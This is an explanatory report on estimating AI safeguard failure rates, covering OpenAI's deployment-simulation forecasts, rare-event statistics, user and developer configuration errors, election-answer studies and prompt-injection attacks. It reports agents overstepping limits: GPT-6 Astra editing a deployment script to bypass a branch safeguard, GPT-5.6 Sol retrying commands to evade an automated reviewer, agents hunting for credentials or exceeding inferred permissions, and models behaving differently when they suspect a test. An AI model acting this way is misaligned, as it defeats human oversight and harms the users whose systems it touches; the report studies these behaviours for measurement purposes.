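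Later cards seem to have dropped the chat forecasts. The model safety chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card has benchmarks but no forecast of violations in ordinary conversations. The corresponding chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October 7 update, and of its October 26 addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra have no section on such a forecast either. It is unclear whether OpenAI resumed the forecasts in the GPT-6.2 card in November. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are the latest known.

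All of these forecasts come from OpenAI, though Anthropic and Google may make similar ones. Any developer with a large chat product has the conversations needed to make them, and outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public chat logs. Forecasts from different companies would be hard to compare, because each company's users ask for different things and each company has its own policies and graders.

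### Simulating coding agents

OpenAI published a forecast for GPT-6 Astra that covered coding. A coding agent opens files, runs programs and sends network requests, and a replay has to supply the result of every action. Rebuilding all the systems involved is impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to anticipate.

OpenAI's solution is to simulate the tools with a second language model. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator a record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time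 when it had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

The GPT-6 Astra forecast used 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's own staff. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each replayed the last turn of every task, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one example, a user asked for emergency changes, and a safeguard blocked the deployment because the code had not come from the approved branch. Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception and tried again.

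OpenAI counted 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. With counts this small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Milder flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. The company later repeated the comparison with GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 tasks and counted 42 serious flags, against 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a reduction of 36%, but the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of more than half.

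These rates fall between model-level and system-level rates. The agents worked with the same instructions and software as in the real product, so the rates cover more than the model alone. But they include flagged actions that someone alerted by the monitor might have stopped in real use. OpenAI treats the rates as evidence about risks inside the company, because its engineers use coding agents differently from its customers.

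Test recognition is a bigger problem here than it was with chat. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the models that had done the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That makes it less likely that Astra has a better record because it behaves well when it suspects a test, but the exclusion misses any suspicion a model doesn't write down.

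OpenAI puts more weight on the test with the judge, which took Astra's replayed session for the real one 42.6% of the time. The two results may be compatible. The judge could compare two sessions but only had to pick the less convincing one, while Astra could look for anything odd in the responses to its own actions. Astra may also tend to wonder whether it is being tested, in real work as well as in replays. Measuring the same signs of awareness in Astra's real coding sessions would help separate these explanations. If the rate there were much lower than 9.6%, the forecast of 0.063% would deserve less trust.

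## How can failures too rare to appear in a sample be estimated?

OpenAI could measure how often GPT-5.4 broke its self-harm policy because a sample of roughly 700,000 turns contained about 26 violations. A failure that happens once in 10 million turns would probably not appear in that sample, but a service that handles a billion turns a day would produce about 100 of them daily. Even one could matter more than thousands of insults if it gave usable help with a biological weapon.

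### The rule of three

If each turn fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent turns is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A developer that finds no failures in n turns can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Turns checked, with no failures | Upper limit per 100,000 turns | Failures a day this allows, at a billion turns a day |
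|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 |
| 700,000 | 0.43 | 4,300 |
| 30 million | 0.01 | 100 |
| 3 billion | 0.0001 | 1 |

Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell them to use it instead of a rate based on reports received after the drug goes on sale. A side effect that nobody saw in a small trial may therefore get a higher official frequency than its true one, because the rule gives only an upper limit, which is higher for smaller samples.

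*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. These questions also apply to AI safeguards. If a grader catches only 80% of failures, the upper limit for 700,000 turns rises from 4,300 failures a day to about 5,400. The limit also holds only if the turns are independent. If they came from 100,000 users, and only a few kinds of user ever trigger the failure, the sample can show only that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 users are of those kinds.

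Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report on driverless cars, made a similar calculation. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

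That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to measure the death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale. An AI developer can replay conversations much faster than a company can test-drive cars, but it still needs about 96 failures for the same precision. For a failure that happens once in 10 million turns, that means grading about 960 million turns, and the grader's false alarms would almost certainly outnumber the real failures.

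### A limit for unknown kinds of failure

The rule of three applies to a failure that is already defined. Williams and colleagues wanted a similar limit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of. Before looking at GPT-5.4's traffic, they predicted that it would contain no new kind of misbehaviour above the lowest rate their audit could reliably detect.

To find that rate, they assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each kind. The threshold is the lowest rate at which a kind of misbehaviour would have no more than a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. This requires an expected count of about 20, since chance pushes such a count below 10 only about once in 200 samples. With some 700,000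 sampled turns, the threshold is

20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%, or about 2.9 per 100,000 turns.

At a billion turns a day, a new kind of misbehaviour could occur almost 29,000 times daily and still be below the threshold.

The assumed number of new kinds makes little difference, since allowing for 100 instead of 10 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption about the auditor matters much more. Williams and colleagues assumed perfect recall, meaning that the audit never overlooks a kind of misbehaviour that occurs 10 or more times, but ten unusual replies among 700,000 could be easy to miss. If the audit overlooked one in ten of these kinds, the chance of missing a given kind at the threshold would be about 10% instead of 0.5%.

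The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, as the team had predicted, but a poor audit would also have found nothing. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common. A developer could test sensitivity directly by planting 10 examples of an invented misbehaviour in the sample and checking whether the audit reports it.

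### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. A test that takes one reply per query records only a pass or a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates each query's probability of producing a bad output. If a thousand queries all pass but the riskiest has a 1% chance of failing, a larger set will probably contain riskier ones.

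Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p of a bad output for each of a few hundred test queries.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities.
3. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the scores and ln n, where a query with that score or higher turns up about once in n queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

If the line is straight, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value, and the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase.

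| Number of queries | −ln p | Riskiest query's chance of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value follows one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line in the tail. They support this assumption with their results and an analogy to how models improve with more training, but they do not prove it.

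For the main test, a model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The team fitted the line to 100–1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000–90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, or about 20 when the line was fitted to 1,000 queries. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of more than 200. Most of the line-based forecasts were better than their average suggests. 72% were within a factor of 10, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

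As a shortcut in these tests, the team calculated the probability that a model would write one exact sentence, such as a statement of which household products make chlorine gas, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 replies to each query and looked for a key ingredient anywhere in the text. Those forecasts were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5, but extended to at most 10,000 queries. The team also varied the instructions a developer might give a model, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

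A developer may care more about the chance of at least one bad output across all queries than about the riskiest query. The chance of no bad outputs is found by multiplying together each query's chance of not producing one. A hundred thousand queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of a bad output together have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Jones and colleagues forecast this overall chance for up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of about a factor of 20.

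They suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, which looks short on a logarithmic chart, but the experiments covered about three. The forecast depends on ten points at the edge of a small sample, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out.

### Importance sampling

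Estimating the probability of a harmful reply to a query by brute force takes a lot of computation, because a developer may have to generate thousands of replies before one is harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test of one reply per request can miss. In its tests, five small open-weight models received 313 harmful requests. Judged only by their most likely replies, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe, with harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 replies to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

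Importance sampling needs far fewer replies. The researcher draws samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for the distortion. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern in its internal activity that goes with refusing. They collect k replies from this version, and a grader marks the harmful ones. For each harmful reply, they compare how likely the original model and the unsafe version were to write exactly that text:

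estimated probability = (1/k) × sum over harmful replies of (original model's probability ÷ unsafe version's probability).

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version does so half the time. A thousand replies from the original would most likely contain no harmful answers, but a thousand from the unsafe version would contain about 500. If the two versions differ only in how often they answer harmfully, each harmful answer gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is then 500 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate.

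In practice the weights vary, and a few replies with enormous weights can dominate the result if the unsafe version hardly ever writes a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives. A more strongly altered model produces more harmful replies, but it worsens this problem because it resembles the original less. The team therefore blends the two models, or lets the unsafe version write only the start of each reply, and picks the settings that should make the estimates vary least.

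The method matched brute-force estimates with 10–20 times fewer samples. It could measure probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 replies, while 500 ordinary replies with no failures would only put the probability below 0.6%. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions, where it reduced the number of samples most when the behaviour was rare.

The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because the brute-force figures came from only 10,000 replies per request. If 10 of those replies were harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the measured rate, and the team left out requests that produced no harmful replies. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling put the probability of a harmful reply at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

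Reweighting also doesn't correct a grader's false alarms. In the example above, the original model writes harmless replies about twice as often as the unsafe version, so a harmless reply has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly marked one of them as harmful, that error would add 0.2 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

### How rewording changes the probability

Angell and colleagues used their method to test how much a query's wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without asking it to make the requests more effective. The table shows the results for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

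| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

For Llama, the probability rose by a factor of about two million. Choosing the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the effect of a typical one, but ordinary sampling on 100 of the requests confirmed that the differences were real. In 100 tries at each wording, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the worst rewordings.

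A precise probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk in ordinary use, where people phrase the same question in many ways. The team instead estimates probabilities for a whole set of queries. If F is the share of queries with a probability at or below some danger level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. The team estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the results for the rest. This was an easy test, because a random split would put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. Results for requests on new subjects would be harder to predict.

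### Rare replies and rare conversations

A failure may be rare because a model seldom gives the bad reply, or because people seldom have the conversation that leads to it. Importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues use it, helps only with rare replies. If a model fails every time in one conversation out of 10 million, a developer who studies 700,000 conversations will probably miss that conversation, however precisely the developer estimates the probability of failure in each one studied.

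Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of deployment simulation sample more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a lightweight filter flags 0.1% of conversations as risky. The developer replays 500,000 flagged conversations and finds 50 failures, a rate of 1 in 10,000. Since flagged conversations are a thousandth of the total, they contribute one failure per 10 million conversations overall. A plain random sample of the same size would probably have found none.

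But the developer also has to sample the conversations that the filter did not flag. If it replays 500,000 of those and finds no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 60 failures per 10 million, which is 60 times the rate it has just measured. Sampling flagged conversations more heavily therefore gives a good estimate of the failures among them but barely lowers the upper limit on the rest.

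All of these methods estimate the tail of a known distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same source, and they do not study what happens when they don't. Extrapolating further or improving the weights cannot account for requests that people will make only once a new model has new abilities. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own proposal. People who deliberately search for failures also change the distribution. For example, a user who rewords a request after each refusal is looking for wordings that a random sample would seldom contain.

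The models in both sets of experiments also had no external filters, so the results are estimates of failure rates for the model alone. A developer could apply the methods to a complete system by counting only harmful replies that also get past the filters. Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but outside testers usually don't. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and, by simulating the user, to longer conversations. The simulated user's behaviour would also have to be realistic.

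### The implant with no recorded failures

Trussell faced the same problem with the contraceptive implant. Fifteen studies had recorded no pregnancies, and he arbitrarily set the failure rate at 0.05%. The rule of three would give that figure as an upper limit only if the studies had covered about 6,000 years of use in total.

Later measurements are higher than Trussell's figure, and their confidence intervals exclude it. Sanders and colleagues found 8 pregnancies among 823 implant users in Utah during the first year, a rate of 1.0 per 100 people (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.0), which is 20 times Trussell's figure. The 0.3% from *Global Contraceptive Failure Rates* (interval 0.1% to 0.9%) is 6 times Trussell's figure.

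The Utah result comes from one group of clinic patients and may not hold elsewhere. Over-reporting may also have inflated both rates, although Sanders and colleagues rechecked every implant pregnancy and changed no classifications. They think their rates for implants and IUDs may be higher than an earlier study's because they searched health records and birth certificates as well as asking participants.

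Trussell's guess of 0.05% was more realistic than a rate of zero, but in a table of failure rates it looks like a measurement. A developer that finds no failures in 700,000 turns can avoid this problem by publishing the count, the number of turns, the upper limit of 0.43 per 100,000 and the share of known failures that its grader catches.

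## How much do mistakes by users and developers add to the failure rate?

Most of the failure rates so far describe a model with the settings its maker chose. In ordinary use, mistakes with safeguards can come from users, who talk to a chatbot or give an agent its tasks, and from outside developers, who build their own products on a company's model. For example, a developer who builds a travel-booking agent on GPT-6 Astra writes the agent's hidden instructions, decides which tools it can use and chooses which of OpenAI's recommended safeguards to include. Travellers who use the agent don't see these choices.

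Users can weaken a safeguard by:

- leaving out facts the model needs, such as a symptom or the state they vote in
- giving an agent more access than the task requires, or telling it never to ask permission
- failing to tell an agent that its permissions have changed
- approving an action without reading what it is
- acting on an answer without checking it

Outside developers can weaken one by:

- omitting a safeguard that the maker's own products include
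- replacing it with a weaker version, or adding instructions that contradict it
- configuring a filter or automated reviewer so that some actions bypass it
- keeping old safeguard settings after switching to a new model

A user's mistake usually affects one conversation or task, while an outside developer's mistake affects everyone who uses the product. A sample of traffic could therefore give a misleading rate if it happens to include or miss one badly built product. Safeguard failures that people cause on purpose need a separate count because they don't result from mistakes.

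### The cost of leaving out the confirmation policy

Trussell's equation also works for safeguards. The typical-use failure rate is the average of the rates in correct and incorrect use, weighted by the share of each. OpenAI's workplace tests, in which every task had a safe solution, provide both rates for the mistake of omitting the confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to get the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 8.0% with the policy and 18.8% without it. If a fifth of deployments omitted the policy, the typical-use rate would be 0.8 × 8.0% + 0.2 × 18.8%, or about 10.2%.

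| Model | With the policy | Without it | If a fifth omitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.7% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.1% |

The one-fifth is invented, and OpenAI made the tasks hard on purpose, so the last column does not estimate how often these agents fail in real use. It can still be used to compare how much the models depend on the policy. Omitting the policy adds 10.8 percentage points to Sol's failure rate and 0.4 to Astra's. The fifth of deployments without the policy would account for 37% of all failures with Sol and 22% with Astra, where it is only slightly above their 20% share of use.

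In this example, Sol's failure rate would fall from 10.2% to 8.0% if every deployment adopted the policy. Switching to Astra, which is less affected by the mistake, would lower the rate further, to 3.1%, even if nobody corrected the mistake.

Luna fails less often than Sol with the policy and more often without it, much as the pill fails less often than the copper IUD only in perfect use. If these small differences are real, Luna would have the lower blended failure rate as long as fewer than about 47% of deployments omit the policy. The table has no margins of error, so the differences could be due to chance.

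The set-up also affects how large an improvement looks. When OpenAI launched Astra, it advertised 89% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol on an internal benchmark of the hardest business scenarios. It added that extra confirmation and automated review improved both models further. In the system card's workplace tests, Astra's failure rate is 82% lower than Sol's without the policy but only 63% lower with it. The 63% figure matters more to customers who keep the default settings.

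The policy helps much more with some harms than with others. For Sol, it cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but data leaks only from 14.1% to 8.8% and unauthorised messages to outsiders from 12.9% to 8.4%. (The rate for transactions can exceed the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated it only over tasks where that harm could occur.) Astra leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%). A purchase is an obvious point for an agent to stop and ask, but it may leak a confidential file without recognising that it should ask. Omitting the policy therefore adds much more risk for an outside developer whose agent spends money than for one whose agent only reads and summarises files.

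### How often do developers omit safeguards?

No AI company is known to publish the share of deployments that use its recommended safeguards. Without that share, nobody can turn the two test rates into a typical-use rate. OpenAI could probably measure it, because its servers receive an outside product's instructions with each request, and software could check them for the policy. It would have to count tasks rather than customers, because if half of all customers omitted the policy but handled only 2% of the tasks, the omission would hardly affect the overall rate.

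The equation also requires the failure rate on the tasks that customers who omit the policy actually run. OpenAI gave its models the same kinds of task with and without the policy, which is the right way to measure the policy's effect, but customers who omit it may run different kinds of task from the rest. Some will have a good reason to omit it, such as an agent that works on a test copy of a database and can't harm anyone. Others may want a fully automatic agent for jobs where a mistake would do serious damage. Sol's blended rate would be 8.3% instead of 10.2% if the tasks without the policy were half as risky as those in the tests, and 13.9% if they were twice as risky.

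Some developers may leave out safety instructions by accident, because they don't know about them. OpenAI's own products all include standard instructions meant to stop the model from deceiving users, but the company omits these when it tests for deception, so its tests resemble use by such a developer. In one test, the model needs a search tool that is broken, and it fails if its final answer doesn't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. OpenAI does not give the failure rates with the instructions included, so we don't know how much omitting them adds.

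A safeguard can also be present but badly configured. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Auto-review uses a second model to check certain commands and block unsafe ones. OpenAI tested what its models do after such a block when the reviewer's configuration has gaps. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and exploited the gaps in 0.3%. Astra did neither, so the same faulty configuration caused failures with only one of the two models.

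An instruction can also directly contradict a safeguard, which is worse than leaving it out. For example, someone might tell an agent with a confirmation policy never to ask permission. OpenAI tried this on dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, which run on Astra. Its testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and sought confirmation, and OpenAI rewrote the policy. The new policy reduced the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, some of which included the instruction never to ask. The software around dots also gives the policy higher priority than Codex does.

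### Approval without reading

A confirmation policy only passes the decision to the user. Suppose the policy reduces Sol's failures solely by making it pause to ask, and users approve half of the bad actions without reading the request. The policy would then prevent half as many failures, and Sol's rate with the policy would rise from 8.0% to 13.4%. If a fifth of deployments still omitted the policy, the blended rate would be about 14.5%. Together, the two mistakes would add 6.5 percentage points, three times as much as the omission alone.

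These failures would be hard to find afterwards. If an agent asks before paying the wrong supplier and the user clicks "approve" without looking, the payment is logged as authorised. A grader that checks only for missing approvals would count this as a success. It would catch the same payment if the agent had made it without asking, although the money goes to the wrong account either way.

Users can also contribute to failures by not saying when permissions have changed. In one test of dots, OpenAI changed something partway through a task, for example by revoking a permission. Dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where the permission change was explicit. In another test, each dot worked through a series of related tasks, and its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so. The dot had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense.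 It overstepped them in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten.

The two tests differ in other ways, and 17 successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 16%. Still, the results suggest that dots respect stated limits more reliably than limits they have to infer. People who hand work to an assistant all day will rarely restate the limits each time, so the second test is probably closer to ordinary use.

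### A medical study with real users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much performance drops when people use a model themselves. They gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, any other source they liked.

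When given the written cases directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. The failure rate for naming a relevant condition rose from about 5% to more than 65%.

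Some participants described the case incompletely, and some received a correct suggestion among several and did not act on it. The models also contributed to the failures. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither person had made a mistake that could explain the difference.

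The gap between 5% and 65% therefore overstates the harm done by users' mistakes. Part of it comes from the models' inconsistency, and even patients who used the models perfectly couldn't expect a rate as low as 5%, because they don't arrive with a complete written summary of their own case. The study measured the quality of advice rather than a safeguard, although advice to call an ambulance does a similar job. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are outdated, having been released in 2024. Current models may ask better questions, so the gap could be very different now.

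Two features of the study would also be useful in tests of safeguards. The first is a control group. Compared with that group, people using a chatbot that was right 95% of the time on its own had no measurable advantage over people using the sources they would otherwise have used. The second is a comparison between simulated patients and real participants. Bean and colleagues found that the simulated patients' conversations did not predict how real participants would fail. A language model playing a patient may describe every symptom clearly, so tests that use simulated people to estimate the effect of user error could miss much of it.

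### Election answers and the developer interface

Before the November 2026 US midterms, a dispute arose over whether a test had measured a chatbot with its safeguards on. Gardner (2026) announced the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit's contractor had collected 151,872 answers to common voter questions from seven AI products, covering 63 closely fought races. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

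Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had used its developer interface for part of the test. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of the result. For them to explain most of it, Claude would have to do much worse through the developer interface. Suppose the testers asked half the questions through each interface, and Claude was wrong 14% of the time on the web, the average for all seven products. It would then have to be wrong more than half the time through the developer interface to produce an overall rate of one in three. The testers should have noticed a gap that wide when they compared the two.

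However, "comparable" is imprecise, so the testers' and Anthropic's accounts could both be partly right. Comparing the two rates for the same questions in the same week would settle the disagreement.

A similar argument followed a 2024 test of five models through developer interfaces, which Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* described. A majority of the expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta told CBS News that its tested model, Llama 2, was for developers. It said that most answers from its consumer product to the same prompts directed people to state election authorities. The testers replied that voters encounter such models through apps that other companies build on them.

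Both sides had a point, since they were describing different products. Meta's figure would apply to people who used Meta's own chatbot, and the testers' figure to people who used an outside app that added no safeguards. A typical-use rate for the model as a whole would require weighting both figures by how many voters used each product, and neither side had that data.

The failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study in September that found fault with nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers, but that count included incomplete answers as well as outdated ones. Anthropic's review, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), credits its safeguards with pointing people to reliable sources. This is compatible with a high error rate, because an answer can give an old registration deadline and still link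 to the official website. Whether the error harms the voter then depends on whether they follow the link.

Some users are less likely to check an AI's answers. Anthropic found that most people asked Claude for information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to ask it to help weigh their options or choose for them. Those contests get less news coverage, so voters have fewer chances to notice a wrong answer.

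Anthropic also published a measurement of exposure, which failure studies usually lack. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), it analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. Requests that broke its election policies made up about 0.002%. Ordinary election conversations were thus about 250 times as common as attempted misuse, which gives honest mistakes far more opportunities to matter. On Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting rose to more than 5%. If a safeguard failed in one election conversation in ten, failures per 100,000 US conversations would have risen from 51 to more than 500 without the safeguard getting any worse.

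### Does a separate rate blame the user?

A company that publishes a low perfect-use rate beside a high typical-use rate seems to blame its customers for the difference. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that people's excessive trust in AI is more than a user-experience problem. Fluent, fast and usually correct answers lead users to stop checking, so their trust grows faster than the system's reliability justifies. A rare serious error may come too late to correct that trust. On this view, a user who approves the hundredth request without reading it has learned to do so from the previous 99. The article is a perspective piece with no new data, but it draws on experiments in which people often accepted incorrect recommendations from AI.

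A single typical-use rate would hide the information needed to reduce it. Sol's hypothetical 10.2% rate could come from a weak model that everyone configures correctly or from a better one that many people configure badly. OpenAI should retrain the model in the first case and make the policy harder to leave out in the second. Separate rates can also show when the design is at fault, since it is difficult to call users careless if the published figures show that an interface leads half of them to make the same mistake.

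The reply is persuasive only when the company also publishes the typical-use rate and gives it at least as much prominence. A perfect-use rate can describe almost nobody, as in the cervical cap trial, where 5% of the women used the device perfectly. The company also decides what counts as correct use, so it could leave out failures by classing them as misuse. Gardner reports significant differences between the chatbots' answers to questions in English and in Spanish. Asking in Spanish isn't a mistake, but a company that tested its safeguards only in English could treat English as part of correct use without saying so. Similarly, it could count a patient's forgetting to mention a stiff neck as misuse, even though a doctor would have asked about such an important symptom.

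A fair rule would count something as a mistake only if the maker had warned against it before the measurement began, in directions the person was likely to see. Every other failure would count against the product. The incorrect-use share would then include failures caused by an outside developer who deleted the confirmation policy despite a clear warning, but not those caused by one who never learned that the standard instructions against deception existed.

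Companies can also remove the opportunity for a mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that software outside the model control permission for an agent's actions. It would approve low-risk actions automatically, require a person's explicit confirmation for medium-risk ones and require an independent check for high-risk ones. If OpenAI built the confirmation step into the payment tool itself, the step would still run when an outside developer left a paragraph out of the instructions. For that mistake, the perfect-use and typical-use rates would be the same, as they are for the contraceptive implant. The user could still approve the payment without reading it, and would be more likely to do so if the tool asked about every small purchase.

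## What happens to the rate when attackers adapt?

Adversarial drift is the change in a safeguard's failure rate as attackers learn and adapt. People who attack an AI safeguard on purpose choose requests they expect to get through, change their approach after a refusal and tell others what works. The failure rate can therefore rise although the safeguard is unchanged, then fall when the developer fixes the weakness. This means researchers can't assume that next year's risk will resemble this year's, or that one user's failure is unrelated to another's. Contraceptive researchers can make both assumptions because a condom doesn't become less effective when other couples discover its weak points.

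### Separate rates for users and attackers

An average failure rate over all traffic can hide attackers almost completely. Suppose a service has a million users who each receive 20 replies a day. Ten of the users are attackers, and each gets forbidden help once a day. That makes 10 failures in 20 million replies, or 0.05 per 100,000. Every attacker succeeds every day, yet the rate is about 1/170 of OpenAI's harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the number of ordinary users doubled, the average rate would halve, but the attackers would succeed just as often.

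A developer could avoid this by reporting ordinary users and attackers separately. It would publish failures per unit of exposure for ordinary users and, for attackers, the chance of success for a given effort, measured in attempts, hours or expertise. Calendar time alone is a poor unit for attackers, because one may try three times in a week while another runs thousands of automated attempts.

The developer would need a rule for deciding who counts as an attacker, because it can't observe intentions. It could use behaviour, such as repeated requests that its monitoring flags as dangerous. It should not define attackers as the users who succeed, because their success rate would then be 100% by definition. Some products already treat suspected attackers differently from other users. When OpenAI judges an account to be higher risk, it has GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests.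 A test with the default settings measures what attackers can do before OpenAI notices them, or after they open a new account.

### Success within 15 attempts

The GPT-6 Astra card includes the kind of result needed to report a failure rate against attackers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions, such as to steal data or send money, in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged across scenarios, was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

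Converting the 8.5% into a rate per attempt requires assumptions about the attempts. If all 15 had the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.085, which makes p about 0.6%. But very different assumptions fit the same result, and they lead to different predictions about what a more persistent attacker could do.

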